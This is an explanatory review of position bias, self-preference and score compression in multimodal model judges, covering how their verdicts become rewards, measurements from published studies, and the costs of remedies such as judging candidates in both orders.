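# Position, self-preference and score-scale biases in multimodal model judges

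## What is a multimodal judge, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A multimodal judge is a model that takes images and text as input and rates or compares the outputs of other models, called generators. These outputs may be pictures made from a written prompt, or captions and answers written about a picture. Developers use such judges because human ratings cost too much at the volumes they need and older automatic measures are crude. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenArena* that these measures often miss fine details of whether an image matches its prompt. Developers first used judges mainly to compare finished models, but they now also use the verdicts to train new ones, so a generator can learn its judge's mistakes.

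### What goes in and what comes out

*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes UnifiedReward, a judge whose inputs are typical. To assess a generated image, it takes an instruction, the image and the caption the image should match. To assess an answer about an image, it takes an instruction, the image, the question and the answer. It returns a score or a statement that one candidate is better than another, sometimes with reasons.

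UnifiedReward learned to judge from human preference data. Other judges are general vision-language models (VLMs), which read images and text and get their criteria from the prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of text judges, compares these two approaches. A prompted judge can switch tasks when the prompt changes, but its output may depend on wording, the order of the candidates and randomness in decoding. A learned reward model gives each candidate a number, usually without explanation, and its criteria come from its training data. Some judges fall between the two types. For example, in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM whether a picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

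### One prompt, three formats

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made 1,024 attempts at the prompt "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", and none was confirmed correct. Suppose a better generator draws four candidates for the same prompt. A is right, B has the pizza on the left, C has two laptops, and D is right but blurred.

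In pointwise judging, the judge sees the prompt and one picture and gives the picture a score. It might give picture A 5 out of 5, then give picture B 4 in a separate call. The two scores are comparable only if the judge uses the scale the same way in both calls. *PosterReward* (2026) calls pointwise judging the dominant approach among reward models.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates together and picks the better one. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives an example prompt with a caption, a list of criteria, Image 1 and Image 2. The judge must answer [1, 2] or [2, 1], and ties are not allowed. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the images, but whether judges follow it has to be measured.

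In the third format, the judge sees all four pictures at once and ranks them. A ranking can also be built from pairwise verdicts by voting or by a tournament, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) explains. However, the number of calls grows quickly, since 4 candidates make 6 pairs, 8 make 28 and 24 make 276, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Until recently there was little to test group rankings against, because the multimodal reward benchmarks before *You Only Judge Once* (2026) contained only pairs. For that paper's benchmark, people ranked eight answers to each question.

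The names of the formats can mislead. In the "pairwise" test in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge scores each of two answers, and a script then picks the higher-scoring one as the winner, or declares a tie if the scores fall in the same range. Because this comparison is computed from scores, it can have the same faults as scoring.

### From comparisons to scores: Bradley–Terry

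The Bradley–Terry model is the standard bridge between the two kinds of verdict. It assumes that each candidate has a hidden score s, and that

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. To estimate scores from recorded choices, we find the scores that make those choices most probable. A reward model does the same with a neural network that computes s from the prompt and the picture, so it can also score pictures that nobody has compared. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on about five million votes from Arena, a public site where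 people choose between two images without knowing which models made them.

Most leaderboards of this kind report Elo ratings, which use the same curve on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Ban and colleagues raised the rating of the image generator FLUX.2-dev by 69 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original version.

The formula has no term for the order in which candidates appear. If a judge favors the first image and the order is random, the fitted scores end up closer together than they should be. If one generator's images always come first, its fitted score will be too high.

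### Three routes from verdict to effect

The simplest use of a verdict is to choose the best of N candidates. The generator produces N images for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the top one. The generator does not change. Bhatnagar tried this on 398 prompts, counting an image as correct only if two separate automatic judges passed it. A single image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was correct for 41.2% of prompts. When a VLM picked one of 16 images, the figure rose to 58.8%. At least one of the 16 was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so for 16.8% of prompts the VLM picked an incorrect image when a correct one was available.

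Verdicts can also produce training data in the form of preference pairs. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues start with N outputs and split them into N/2 pairs. UnifiedReward picks a winner in each pair, then scores every output separately. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser form the final pair, and the rest are discarded. The final pairs are used for direct preference optimization (DPO), which shifts the generator towards the chosen output and away from the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO takes little compute and is stable because it doesn't need a judge once the pairs exist. However, the pairs stay fixed while the generator changes, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe of text models in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

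Reinforcement learning uses the judge throughout training. The generator produces images, the judge scores them, an update makes high-scoring images more likely, and the cycle repeats. In the usual formulation, given by Su and colleagues, training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

In Ban and colleagues' recipe, each training step generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 in all. A language model writes a checklist of questions for each prompt in advance, and a VLM judge answers them for each image. The share of "yes" answers is one part of the reward, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies another. Training then uses how far an image's combined reward is above or below the average for the same prompt, as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also does. Some of the checks compare an image with one from the original generator,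 and the judge sees each of these pairs in both orders to guard against position bias.

### Random error and bias

A judge's score can be modeled as the true quality plus a constant bias and a random error. The random error varies when the same judge sees the same input again. Li and colleagues illustrate how this can lead a pointwise judge to score A above B on one run and B above A on the next. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance of the random error by n but does not reduce the bias.

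Adding more labels from a VLM may not fix the errors in its labels. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, trained an image generator partly on pairs labelled by a VLM. They point out that simply pooling these with human labels biases the training objective, because the VLM's choices generally differ from people's. They correct for the VLM's errors by measuring their effect on a small set of pairs that people have also labelled, so the correction depends on information from outside the judge.

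Three biases recur in multimodal judges, and the laptop prompt can illustrate each:

- Position bias: shown A and then D, the judge picks A; shown D and then A, it picks D.
- Self-preference, or family preference where it extends to related models: the judge places blurred D above sharp A because D comes from a generator by the judge's own maker.
- Score compression: A and B both get 4 out of 5, a false tie, although B has the pizza on the wrong side.

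Scores that change between runs are random error, not a fourth bias, but they often trouble the same judges that compress their scores.

### The 2024 benchmark

Most of this vocabulary entered the multimodal field with *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where MLLM stands for "multimodal large language model". The researchers collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including charts, mathematics, web pages and photographs, and had six models write about 17,000 responses. Six of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. Eleven models then judged the responses in three formats: a score from 1 to 5, a comparison of two answers with ties allowed, and a ranking of a whole batch.

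GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, came closest to the human labels. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.490. In pair comparison, its accuracy was 0.636 with ties and 0.773 without. Its rankings had an average distance of 0.361 from the human ones, where 0 is a perfect match. Chen and colleagues concluded that these judges agree with people well in pair comparison but much less well in scoring and ranking.

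The three numbers alone can't establish that, because a correlation, an accuracy and a distance have no common scale. Better evidence comes from annotators who reviewed GPT-4V's verdicts and agreed with 79.3% of the comparisons, 69.9% of the scores and 62.1% of the rankings. GPT-4V was also most consistent on comparisons and least consistent on rankings. Over six runs, it gave the same answer more than half the time for 67.5% of the comparisons, 61.1% of the scores and 41.8% of the rankings.

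Chen and colleagues also named the biases they found:

| Name in the benchmark | What they observed |
|---|---|
| Egocentric bias | GPT-4V slightly favored its own answers; Gemini scored all sources alike |
| Position bias | LLaVA and CogVLM kept choosing the same place; LLaVA returned the order "ABCD" in 88.2% of rankings |
| "High-Score" bias | Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM gave mostly scores around 4, and Gemini seldom gave 1 or 2 |
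| Length bias | Padding an answer without changing its meaning raised its score by 0.6 points (GPT-4V) and 0.75 points (Gemini) |

The first three are early signs of self-preference, position bias and score compression, more than measurements of them. The egocentric result, for instance, rests largely on how each judge distributed its scores across sources, and a judge that gives its own answers higher scores may have written better answers. The judges also scored only text about images, not generated images, and all of them are now several generations old.

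### Why agreement with people can hide all three

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with human ratings, but a judge can score well on this measure and still have any of the three biases.

Average accuracy does not reveal position bias. When candidates appear in random order, a judge that decides 60% of pairs correctly on the evidence and picks the first candidate in the other 40% is right on half of that 40%, so its accuracy is 80%. A judge that is unaffected by order but misjudges one pair in five is also 80% accurate. Only swapping the candidates and checking whether the verdict changes can distinguish the two judges.

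Self-preference is easy to overlook because it affects few of the test items. With ten generators and every pairing equally common, each generator appears in one comparison out of five. If a judge wrongly favors one generator in a tenth of its comparisons, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but that generator's win rate rises by ten.

A judge can compress its scores into a narrow range and still correlate perfectly with human ratings. This happens if people rate five pictures 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. Rounding to whole numbers would turn all five of the judge's scores into 4, and an accuracy figure that excludes ties would then leave out the pairs that the judge failed to separate.

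Human ratings are also an inconsistent standard. Su and colleagues cite agreement between annotators as low as 73%, and they found that a judge can get better at matching human preferences while getting worse at reading images. HPSv3, a reward model built by training a VLM on preference data, scores 10.2 points higher than the original VLM on one standard test of predicting human choices. But it scores 16.6 points lower on Winoground, which tests whether a model can tell how people and objects relate to each other.

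In Bhatnagar's study, people compared single images from a generator trained with reinforcement learning against images that a VLM had picked out of 16 from the untrained version. They put the trained generator 5.5 points ahead, but a different VLM judging the same 796 images put the picked ones half a point ahead. By the published error rates, this second VLM agreed with people on roughly 89% of the images. It accepted 95.0% of the correct images from either source, but it also accepted 34.7% of the wrong images the first VLM had picked, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained generator. Bhatnagar's explanation is that wrong images picked by a VLM tend to be wrong in ways that VLMs overlook.

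## How often does the order of the candidates decide the verdict?

To test for position bias, researchers show a judge the same pair twice, swapping the candidates the second time, and check whether the winner changes. In two such tests, one on graphic designs and one on answers about charts, the swap changed the winner in 36% to 87% of pairs, depending on the judge. Those judges were open models, most of them small. Swapping also changes the verdicts of stronger proprietary judges, but how often is harder to compare because researchers measure the effect in different ways.

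### Three measures

The most direct measure is the share of order-inconsistent pairs (f). A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would change its winner after a swap in half of all pairs, so an f near 50% can come from guessing, but an f well above 50% requires a bias towards one position. Some changes are random errors that would have occurred without a swap, and asking the same question again in the same order measures how common they are.

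Another measure is how often the judge picks the candidate in first place. If it judges every pair in both orders and order has no effect, it picks the first candidate half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of text judges, reports the distance from one half, which was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Pairs in which the first place wins both times raise the share of first-place picks, and pairs in which the second place wins both times lower it. If there are no ties, the distance is half the difference between the two groups, so Qwen 3 8B must have been inconsistent on at least 38% of pairs. The low figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't rule out high inconsistency, because a judge that favors the first place in 20% of pairs and the second place in another 20% would have a distance of zero.

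The last measure, written a, is accuracy on the consistent pairs alone. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four text judges' verdicts matched the reference answer on 60–69% of these pairs. On the inconsistent pairs, the verdict from the original order matched only 47–51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The comparison makes the judges look somewhat better than they are, because the consistent pairs are probably easier. Pan and colleagues note in their survey that position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality.

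### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Suppose people prefer picture A to picture D, and a judge picks whichever comes first. It is right when A comes first and wrong when D does. Every inconsistent pair works this way, so over the two orders it contributes exactly one half to accuracy, whichever place the judge favors. This gives

overall accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f/2.

An overall accuracy of 80% can therefore come from a judge that is never swayed by order and is right on 80% of pairs (f = 0, a = 80%), or from one that lets order decide 40% of pairs and is right on all the others (f = 40%, a = 100%). A judge that always picks the first candidate gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

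### Graphic designs: TASTE

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published breakdown for image judges. Its dataset contains posters, logos, flyers and similar designs made by four image generators. Ten professional designers, in two panels of five, compared the designs on nine criteria, such as typography, color harmony and spatial accuracy. Each criterion had 80 prompts with six pairs per prompt, for a total of 4,320 pairs.

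Six open models then judged every pair in both orders. Each received the designers' brief, the criterion with a short explanation, and the two images, labelled A and B. The models always chose their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause the changes in verdict between orders. Zhu and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the panel's majority, and gave half a point for an inconsistent pair. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

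| Judge | Inconsistent pairs (f) | Accuracy on consistent pairs (a) | Overall accuracy, reported | Overall accuracy, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9% | 61.3% | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.9% | 54.6% | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 86.8% | 65.6% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1% | 55.0% | 52.5% | 52.2% |

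For Qwen3-VL-4B, the sum is 0.225 × 0.630 + 0.775 × 0.5 = 0.529, and the reported accuracy is 0.530. Position decided 77.5% of this judge's pairs, yet its overall accuracy is nearly the same as Gemma-3-27B's, which was inconsistent on 44% of its pairs.

The three Qwen judges became steadily more consistent with size, but no more accurate overall. The 4B model chose the designers' favorite in both orders on about 14% of pairs and the other design in both orders on about 8%. For the 32B model, these figures were 30% and 23%, so consistent mistakes rose almost as much as consistent correct choices. The 32B model's f of 46% is also close to the 50% expected from random choice.

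Zhu and colleagues see a trade-off in the table, where judges that fall back on position more often are more accurate on the pairs they judge consistently. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94, but it depends heavily on Kimi-VL, the one row that the formula fails to reproduce. Kimi-VL's reported overall accuracy implies about 57% accuracy on consistent pairs, not the reported 65.6%. The mismatch may come from how the researchers averaged over criteria, since Kimi-VL had only about 35 consistent pairs out of 480 on visual hierarchy. With 57% in that row, the correlation drops to 0.77 at most, which is weak evidence from six models. Selection could also produce the pattern, because a judge that is consistent only on the easiest pairs will look accurate on them.

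Position bias is only part of the reason for the low overall accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also tested three scoring models that rate one image at a time, so order can't affect them. These models reached accuracies of 49.9%, 52.2% and 54.3%, no better as a group than the six judges. The task is hard for people as well. A randomly chosen designer agreed with the panel's majority on 74.1% of pairs, and the panel split three to two on almost half of the pairs.

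Consistency depended heavily on the criterion. All six judges were most consistent when asked which design was better overall for its intended purpose and style. Qwen3-VL-4B was inconsistent on 53% of pairs for that question, compared with 90% for color harmony. Zhu and colleagues conclude that abstract criteria, such as color harmony and mood, produce the most position bias in every model. But in their data the two largest judges, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-27B, were most inconsistent on whether the colors matched the description, which is among the more concrete criteria.

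### Answers about charts

In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested open models of up to 9 billion parameters as judges of chart captions and answers to questions about charts, written by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. The swap test covered the ten judges that usually answered in the required format.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed after a swap |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.8% |
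| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 35.9% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 39.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 42.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 45.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 50.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 59.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.9% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 77.0% |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 79.2% |

Size does not explain the differences in consistency, since LLaVA-Next has as many parameters as the two most consistent judges. Training a model to evaluate others doesn't guarantee consistency either. LLaVA-Critic was trained this way and had the highest accuracy of all, but it still changed about four verdicts in ten.

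LLaVA-Next also had one of the highest accuracies, about 75% on each of the three sets of texts. This is hard to reconcile with the 77% of its verdicts that changed with the order. When a judge's verdict changes, it can be right in at most one of the two orders, so LLaVA-Next's accuracy averaged over both orders could not exceed 23% + 38.5% = 61.5%. The same limit for XGen-MM is 60.4%, but its reported accuracies run from 71% to 75%. The figures are compatible only if the accuracies come from a single order. In that case, a judge that tends to choose one position can score well if the better answer is usually in that position.

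This study also measures accuracy as agreement with two larger models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B. Laskar and colleagues had two people check 100 sampled responses, and the people's ratings differed from the larger models' by less than one point on a five-point scale. Relying on models for the reference answers weakens the accuracy figures but not the table above, because the swap test needs no reference answers.

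### Stronger judges

The 2024 benchmark *MLLM-as-a-Judge* found position bias mainly in weaker open models. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the bias has persisted.

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, showed judges two edits of one image, made from the same instruction, and allowed ties. The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4o running an established scoring prompt. To separate position effects from random error, the researchers compared swapping the order of the edits with repeating the question unchanged. Repetition changed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and swapping changed more for every judge. The effect was largest for Qwen3.5-Plus, which changed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% after a repeat, so random error accounts for only a small part of its inconsistency.

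Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most stable of the five judges when the order of the candidates was swapped. Kimi K2.5 ranked first on the study's measure of agreement with people but third on stability.

The other study is *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, which ran three judges on HPDv3, a large set of image pairs with human preferences. It reports accuracy in the dataset's original order and again with each pair reversed. Consistent pairs add the same amount to both accuracies, so the gap between them comes only from inconsistent pairs, and f must be at least as large as the gap. Each inconsistent pair is judged wrongly in one of the two orders, so f can be at most twice the average error rate. The last column gives the resulting range, assuming no ties.

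| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Average | Possible range of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 67.2% | 35–66% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 72.4% | 33–55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 30–47% |

Such gaps also imply that the dataset mostly puts the preferred image in the position that the judges favor. If the preferred images had been split evenly between first and second position, a constant pull towards one position would have helped as often as it hurt, and the gap would have been near zero. Anyone who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only in the original order would have credited it with 91.7%, about 15 points more than its average over both orders.

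*Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues that position bias doesn't depend on a model's ability, because the gaps are similar. This evidence is thin, since the gap is only a lower limit on f and the possible ranges are wide. TASTE measured f directly and found it 31 points lower for the largest Qwen model than for the smallest.

In the same paper, giving the judges a list of criteria that a model had written without human examples shrank the gaps only slightly, to between 27.8 and 31.6 points. When the criteria drew on examples of human preferences with reasons, the gaps fell to between 8.9 and 10.3 points, and average accuracy rose to 85–91%. With clearer criteria, the judges could evidently tell many of these images apart. The examples came from each benchmark's own training data, though, so the gain may be smaller where no such examples exist.

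### Where the effect comes from

Position bias comes partly from how these models process several images. A model processes its input as a sequence, and a mechanism called attention lets each piece of the input draw on others. In most vision-language models, attention between images is causal, meaning that each piece can draw only on what came before it. The model can therefore use the first image when it processes the second, but not the reverse. This makes sense for text, which has a natural order, but the model also treats two candidate pictures as ordered when they are not.

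*Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measures how a picture's position affects accuracy, using a task that favors no position. A model receives between 5 and 20 unrelated pictures and one question, such as how many cats there are, and must answer it separately for each picture. Open models did best on the last pictures. With 20 pictures, OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose from 36.8% at the beginning to 50.2% at the end, compared with 34.5% for random guessing. GPT-4o did better on the first and last pictures than on those in the middle.

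To find the source of the bias, Tian and colleagues changed only the attention between images. In one version each image could attend only to itself, and in another every image could attend to every other. Both changes made accuracy much more even across positions, which is good evidence that causal attention between images is a main source of the bias. Both also lowered accuracy, probably because the models had not been trained that way. A blend of causal and two-way attention, applied in every second layer, avoided most of that loss. For one model, Idefics2, the blend cut the share of answers that differed between the best and worst orderings from 42% to 12% on questions where image order should not matter.

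These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the task tests how well a model reads each picture, not which one it prefers. A model that reads the last image best may not choose it. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, describe the judges in TASTE as falling back on the first image.

In *Logit-Attention Divergence*, Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a caption and several pictures and asked for the number of the matching picture. With eight pictures, LLaVA-OneVision chose the seventh in 49% of cases and never chose the fourth, even when it was the match. When the matching picture was seventh, the model was right 98.9% of the time.

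Xian and colleagues then examined where the model's attention went just before it answered. In five examples with the right picture in place 4, attention peaked at place 4 while the output favored place 3. The model had apparently located the right picture but gave the wrong place. Support for this varies across other tasks. On one test of spotting forged images, the model's own answers were correct 35.0% of the time, while answers read from its attention were correct 86.0% of the time. On a test of visual quality, which is closest to what a judge does, the figures were 49.8% and 49.0%. This mismatch between attention and output therefore explains many errors when the right picture is easy to identify, but there is little sign so far that it explains errors in judging quality.

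Attention also has a position bias. When the wrong pictures closely resembled the right one, answers taken directly from attention were correct 42.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the normal output. Correcting for the positions that attention favors regardless of content raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

*Will the Judge Flip?* provides related evidence from text judges. Using the judge's internal activity just before its verdict, a simple linear classifier predicted whether swapping the candidates would change the winner better than a predictor that used only other features of the same evaluation, including the verdict. The internal activity therefore contains some information about the inconsistency before the candidates are swapped.

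### Why a fixed correction is not enough

The simplest account of position bias adds one term, b, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first is chosen) = sigmoid(s_first − s_second + b).

With b = 1, an image that leads by 2 wins in either position. An image that leads by 0.5 tends to lose when it comes second, because the bonus for first place outweighs its lead. Close pairs are therefore the most likely to get inconsistent verdicts, as Pan and colleagues report. This could also be why better criteria help. If they widen the gap the judge finds between two images, the bonus decides fewer verdicts.

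Estimating b from a sample of verdicts and subtracting it removes the position bias only if b is the same for every pair. Suppose b is 1.5 for posters and −0.5 for photographs, and the judge sees equal numbers of both. The average is 0.5. After subtracting it, posters still have a bonus of 1 for first place and photographs a bonus of 1 for second place. The judge now picks each place about equally often, so the position share looks unbiased, but verdicts on close pairs of either kind still depend on the order.

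The TASTE figures alone can't show whether b shifts in this way, because a fixed b would also produce more inconsistency on criteria where the judge sees little difference between designs. Xian and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They moved the correct picture through all eight places, recorded the output each time, and found that the model's bias towards each place changed with the correct picture's position. The model gave almost the same set of eight scores whether the correct picture was in place 6, 7 or 8. Subtracting one fixed set of numbers from these three sets leaves them nearly identical, so the correction can't recover which picture was correct.

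They compared PriDe, a fixed correction, with their own adaptive method, which adjusts to each case. The adaptive method estimates a separate bias for each possible location of the right picture, uses attention to guess the location, and subtracts the matching bias. With four randomly chosen pictures, LLaVA-OneVision was right 67.5% of the time without correction, 68.0% with PriDe and 98.7% with the adaptive method. PriDe improved the other two models' accuracy by 7 and 12 points. It may also have done worse because it was fitted on only five examples, although the adaptive method had the same five.

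A fixed correction can lower accuracy when it is applied to a different kind of picture set from the one it was fitted on. When the researchers fitted PriDe on random pictures and applied it to sets of similar-looking ones, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 43.0%. The adaptive method, fitted in the same way, raised it to 65.9%. With random pictures, telling the models to avoid position bias lowered the accuracy of all three, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 67.5% to 50.5%.

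The adaptive method requires access to a model's attention, which users of a proprietary judge generally don't have. They can still control the order of the candidates.

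## Does showing the candidates in both orders solve the problem?

Showing the candidates in both orders only partly solves the problem. It prevents either candidate from gaining an advantage from its position, provided the judge favors that position equally strongly whichever image is there. But it doesn't make the judge better at telling good images from bad ones, and developers who discard every verdict that changes with the order can lose more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Whether removing the bias is worth that loss depends on how strongly position influences the particular judge.

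### The remedies and their costs

Randomizing the order of the candidates is the remedy that takes the least compute, since it needs only one call per pair. Over many pairs, each generator appears in the favored position about equally often. But the order can still affect individual verdicts, and there is no way to tell which ones a swap would have changed.

The other remedies need at least two calls. Under the two-order rule, a candidate wins only if the judge picks it in both orders. The usual source for this rule is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of text judges. In GenArena, Li and colleagues apply the rule to generated images and require the judge to name a winner in each call. If the two calls conflict, each image gets half a win.

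*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, notes that developers also use the rule widely when producing preference data for training. Some discard the conflicting verdicts. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) edited photos step by step to make vision-language models choose them, and their main method counted only the votes that stayed the same when the candidates were swapped.

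Averaging the scores from both orders keeps more of the information. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), the judge scores both answers in each order, and the answer with the higher average score wins. A strong preference in one order can then outweigh a weak one in the other.

With more than two candidates, the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three images to 24 for four. Rotating the images through the positions and taking a vote requires fewer runs of the judge.

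| Remedy | Calls per comparison | If the verdicts conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | The conflict goes unnoticed |
| Two-order rule | 2 | Tie |
| Averaging scores or probabilities | 2 | The stronger preference wins |
| Voting over k orders | k | The most frequent choice wins |
| Discarding | 2 or more | The comparison drops out of the data |

Some researchers would rather train the judge to be less biased. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes double judging as a compromise that doubles the cost without making the judge more reliable. It instead trains a text judge on examples in both orders. Training can help image judges too, but it may leave much of the bias in place. When *VisionQ* (2026) shifted the candidate images by one position, the judge still chose the same image on 37% of questions before training and 58% afterwards.

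### A worked example

Suppose picture A is better than picture D by d = 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the judge adds a bonus of b = 1 to whichever picture comes first. Then

P(A wins when first) = sigmoid(0.5 + 1) = 82%

P(A wins when second) = sigmoid(0.5 − 1) = 38%.

Without position bias, A would win 62% of the time in either place.

If the judge always gives its more probable answer, it picks A in one order and D in the other. The two verdicts together count as a tie, and the evidence that A is better is lost.

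If the judge instead draws its answers at random with these probabilities, A wins both times in 31% of cases, D wins both times in 11%, and the verdicts conflict in the remaining 58%. Discarding the conflicts leaves 42% of the comparisons, and A wins 73% of those. The bonus does not affect the 73%, because the odds of A rather than D winning twice are e^(2d) for any b. Discarding conflicts therefore favors the right picture but exaggerates A's lead.

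Averaging the two probabilities gives A a 60% chance, which is also what random order gives in the long run. This corresponds to a lead of about 0.40, slightly below the true lead of 0.50. Averaging the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), recovers the true lead because log-odds undo the sigmoid. They are 1.5 when A is first and −0.5 when A is second, so their average is exactly 0.5.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculate how much averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders shrinks a candidate's lead. When the candidates are close in quality, averaging multiplies the lead by about 1 − D², where D is the judge's rate of choosing the first of two equally good candidates minus its rate of choosing the second. In the example, these rates are 73% and 27%, so D is 0.46 and about 79% of the lead remains. If a judge picks the first of two equally good candidates 90% of the time, only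 about 36% remains.

Their data on text judges fit this prediction closely. Across 15 judges, averaging over both orders preserved a median of 93% of the sensitivity to quality that they estimated by modeling position explicitly. For one judge, Llama-4-Scout, it preserved 54%. Anyone who drops judges for low sensitivity could therefore drop some whose real problem is position bias.

Averaging log-odds requires the judge's probabilities, but many services return only a verdict. One alternative is to estimate b from many verdicts. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) recommends considering this alternative because a second call on the same pair may not be the best use of a limited budget.

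*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows when the position bias b can be estimated without swapping any pair. Suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, seeing the first-named picture first each time. The quality differences around this loop add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. With real verdicts the sum is noisy, so many loops are needed. If there are only two generators and one's pictures always come first, no such loop exists, and the data cannot separate quality from position.

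### When the bonus depends on the image

The loop method assumes that b is the same for every pair. Swapping requires only that b stay the same when the two images in a pair trade places, so b can differ between posters and photographs and still cancel within each pair.

Suppose that picture A gets no bonus for coming first, while picture D gets a bonus of 2. A's log-odds are then 0.5 when it is first and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 when it is second. The average is −0.5, so D appears to lead by as much as A really does. In general, the average is

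d + (b_A − b_D) / 2.

Showing two pictures in both orders can't distinguish a better picture from one that benefits more from being shown first. The two orders give two verdict probabilities, but there are three unknowns: the difference in quality and how much each picture benefits from first place. Repeating the comparisons doesn't help, because it only measures the same two probabilities again.

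*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), which tested judges that pick the best of several generated pictures, provides weak evidence of this problem. Its table of choices by position implies that moving a picture from second position to first raised the odds that the smaller Qwen judge chose it about fourfold for pictures from GPT-Image and nine- to elevenfold for pictures from the other three generators. However, the pictures faced different competitors in different positions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the bonus for being shown first.

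### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

Huang and colleagues applied the two-order rule to their five judges of image edits. The table below shows how many pairs each judge decided and how often it agreed with people on those pairs. Some pairs are undecided even with a single order because the judges could declare a tie.

| Judge | Decided, one order | Accuracy | Decided, two-order rule | Accuracy |
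|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.1% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

For four judges, the remaining verdicts were more accurate. The rule only removed verdicts, so this doesn't mean that the judges improved. The figures imply that, for every judge, more than half of the removed verdicts had been correct, and about two thirds for Kimi K2.5.

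Checking for the same verdict in both orders can't catch errors that a judge makes regardless of position. Qwen3.5-Plus named the same winner in both orders on 31% of pairs, but on almost two thirds of those it chose the edit that people had rejected.

The rule can also lower measured accuracy. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested the rule on text judges with two benchmarks. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the rule raised Gemini Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points and had no clear effect on the other judges. On LLMBar, where the wrong answers are deliberately misleading, it lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points.

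These losses make sense if a tie counts as a miss. When one answer is clearly better, a single call gets half of the conflicting pairs right on average, while declaring a tie gets none of them right. Accuracy therefore falls by half the share of conflicting pairs, so a judge that contradicts itself on 20% of pairs loses 10 percentage points.

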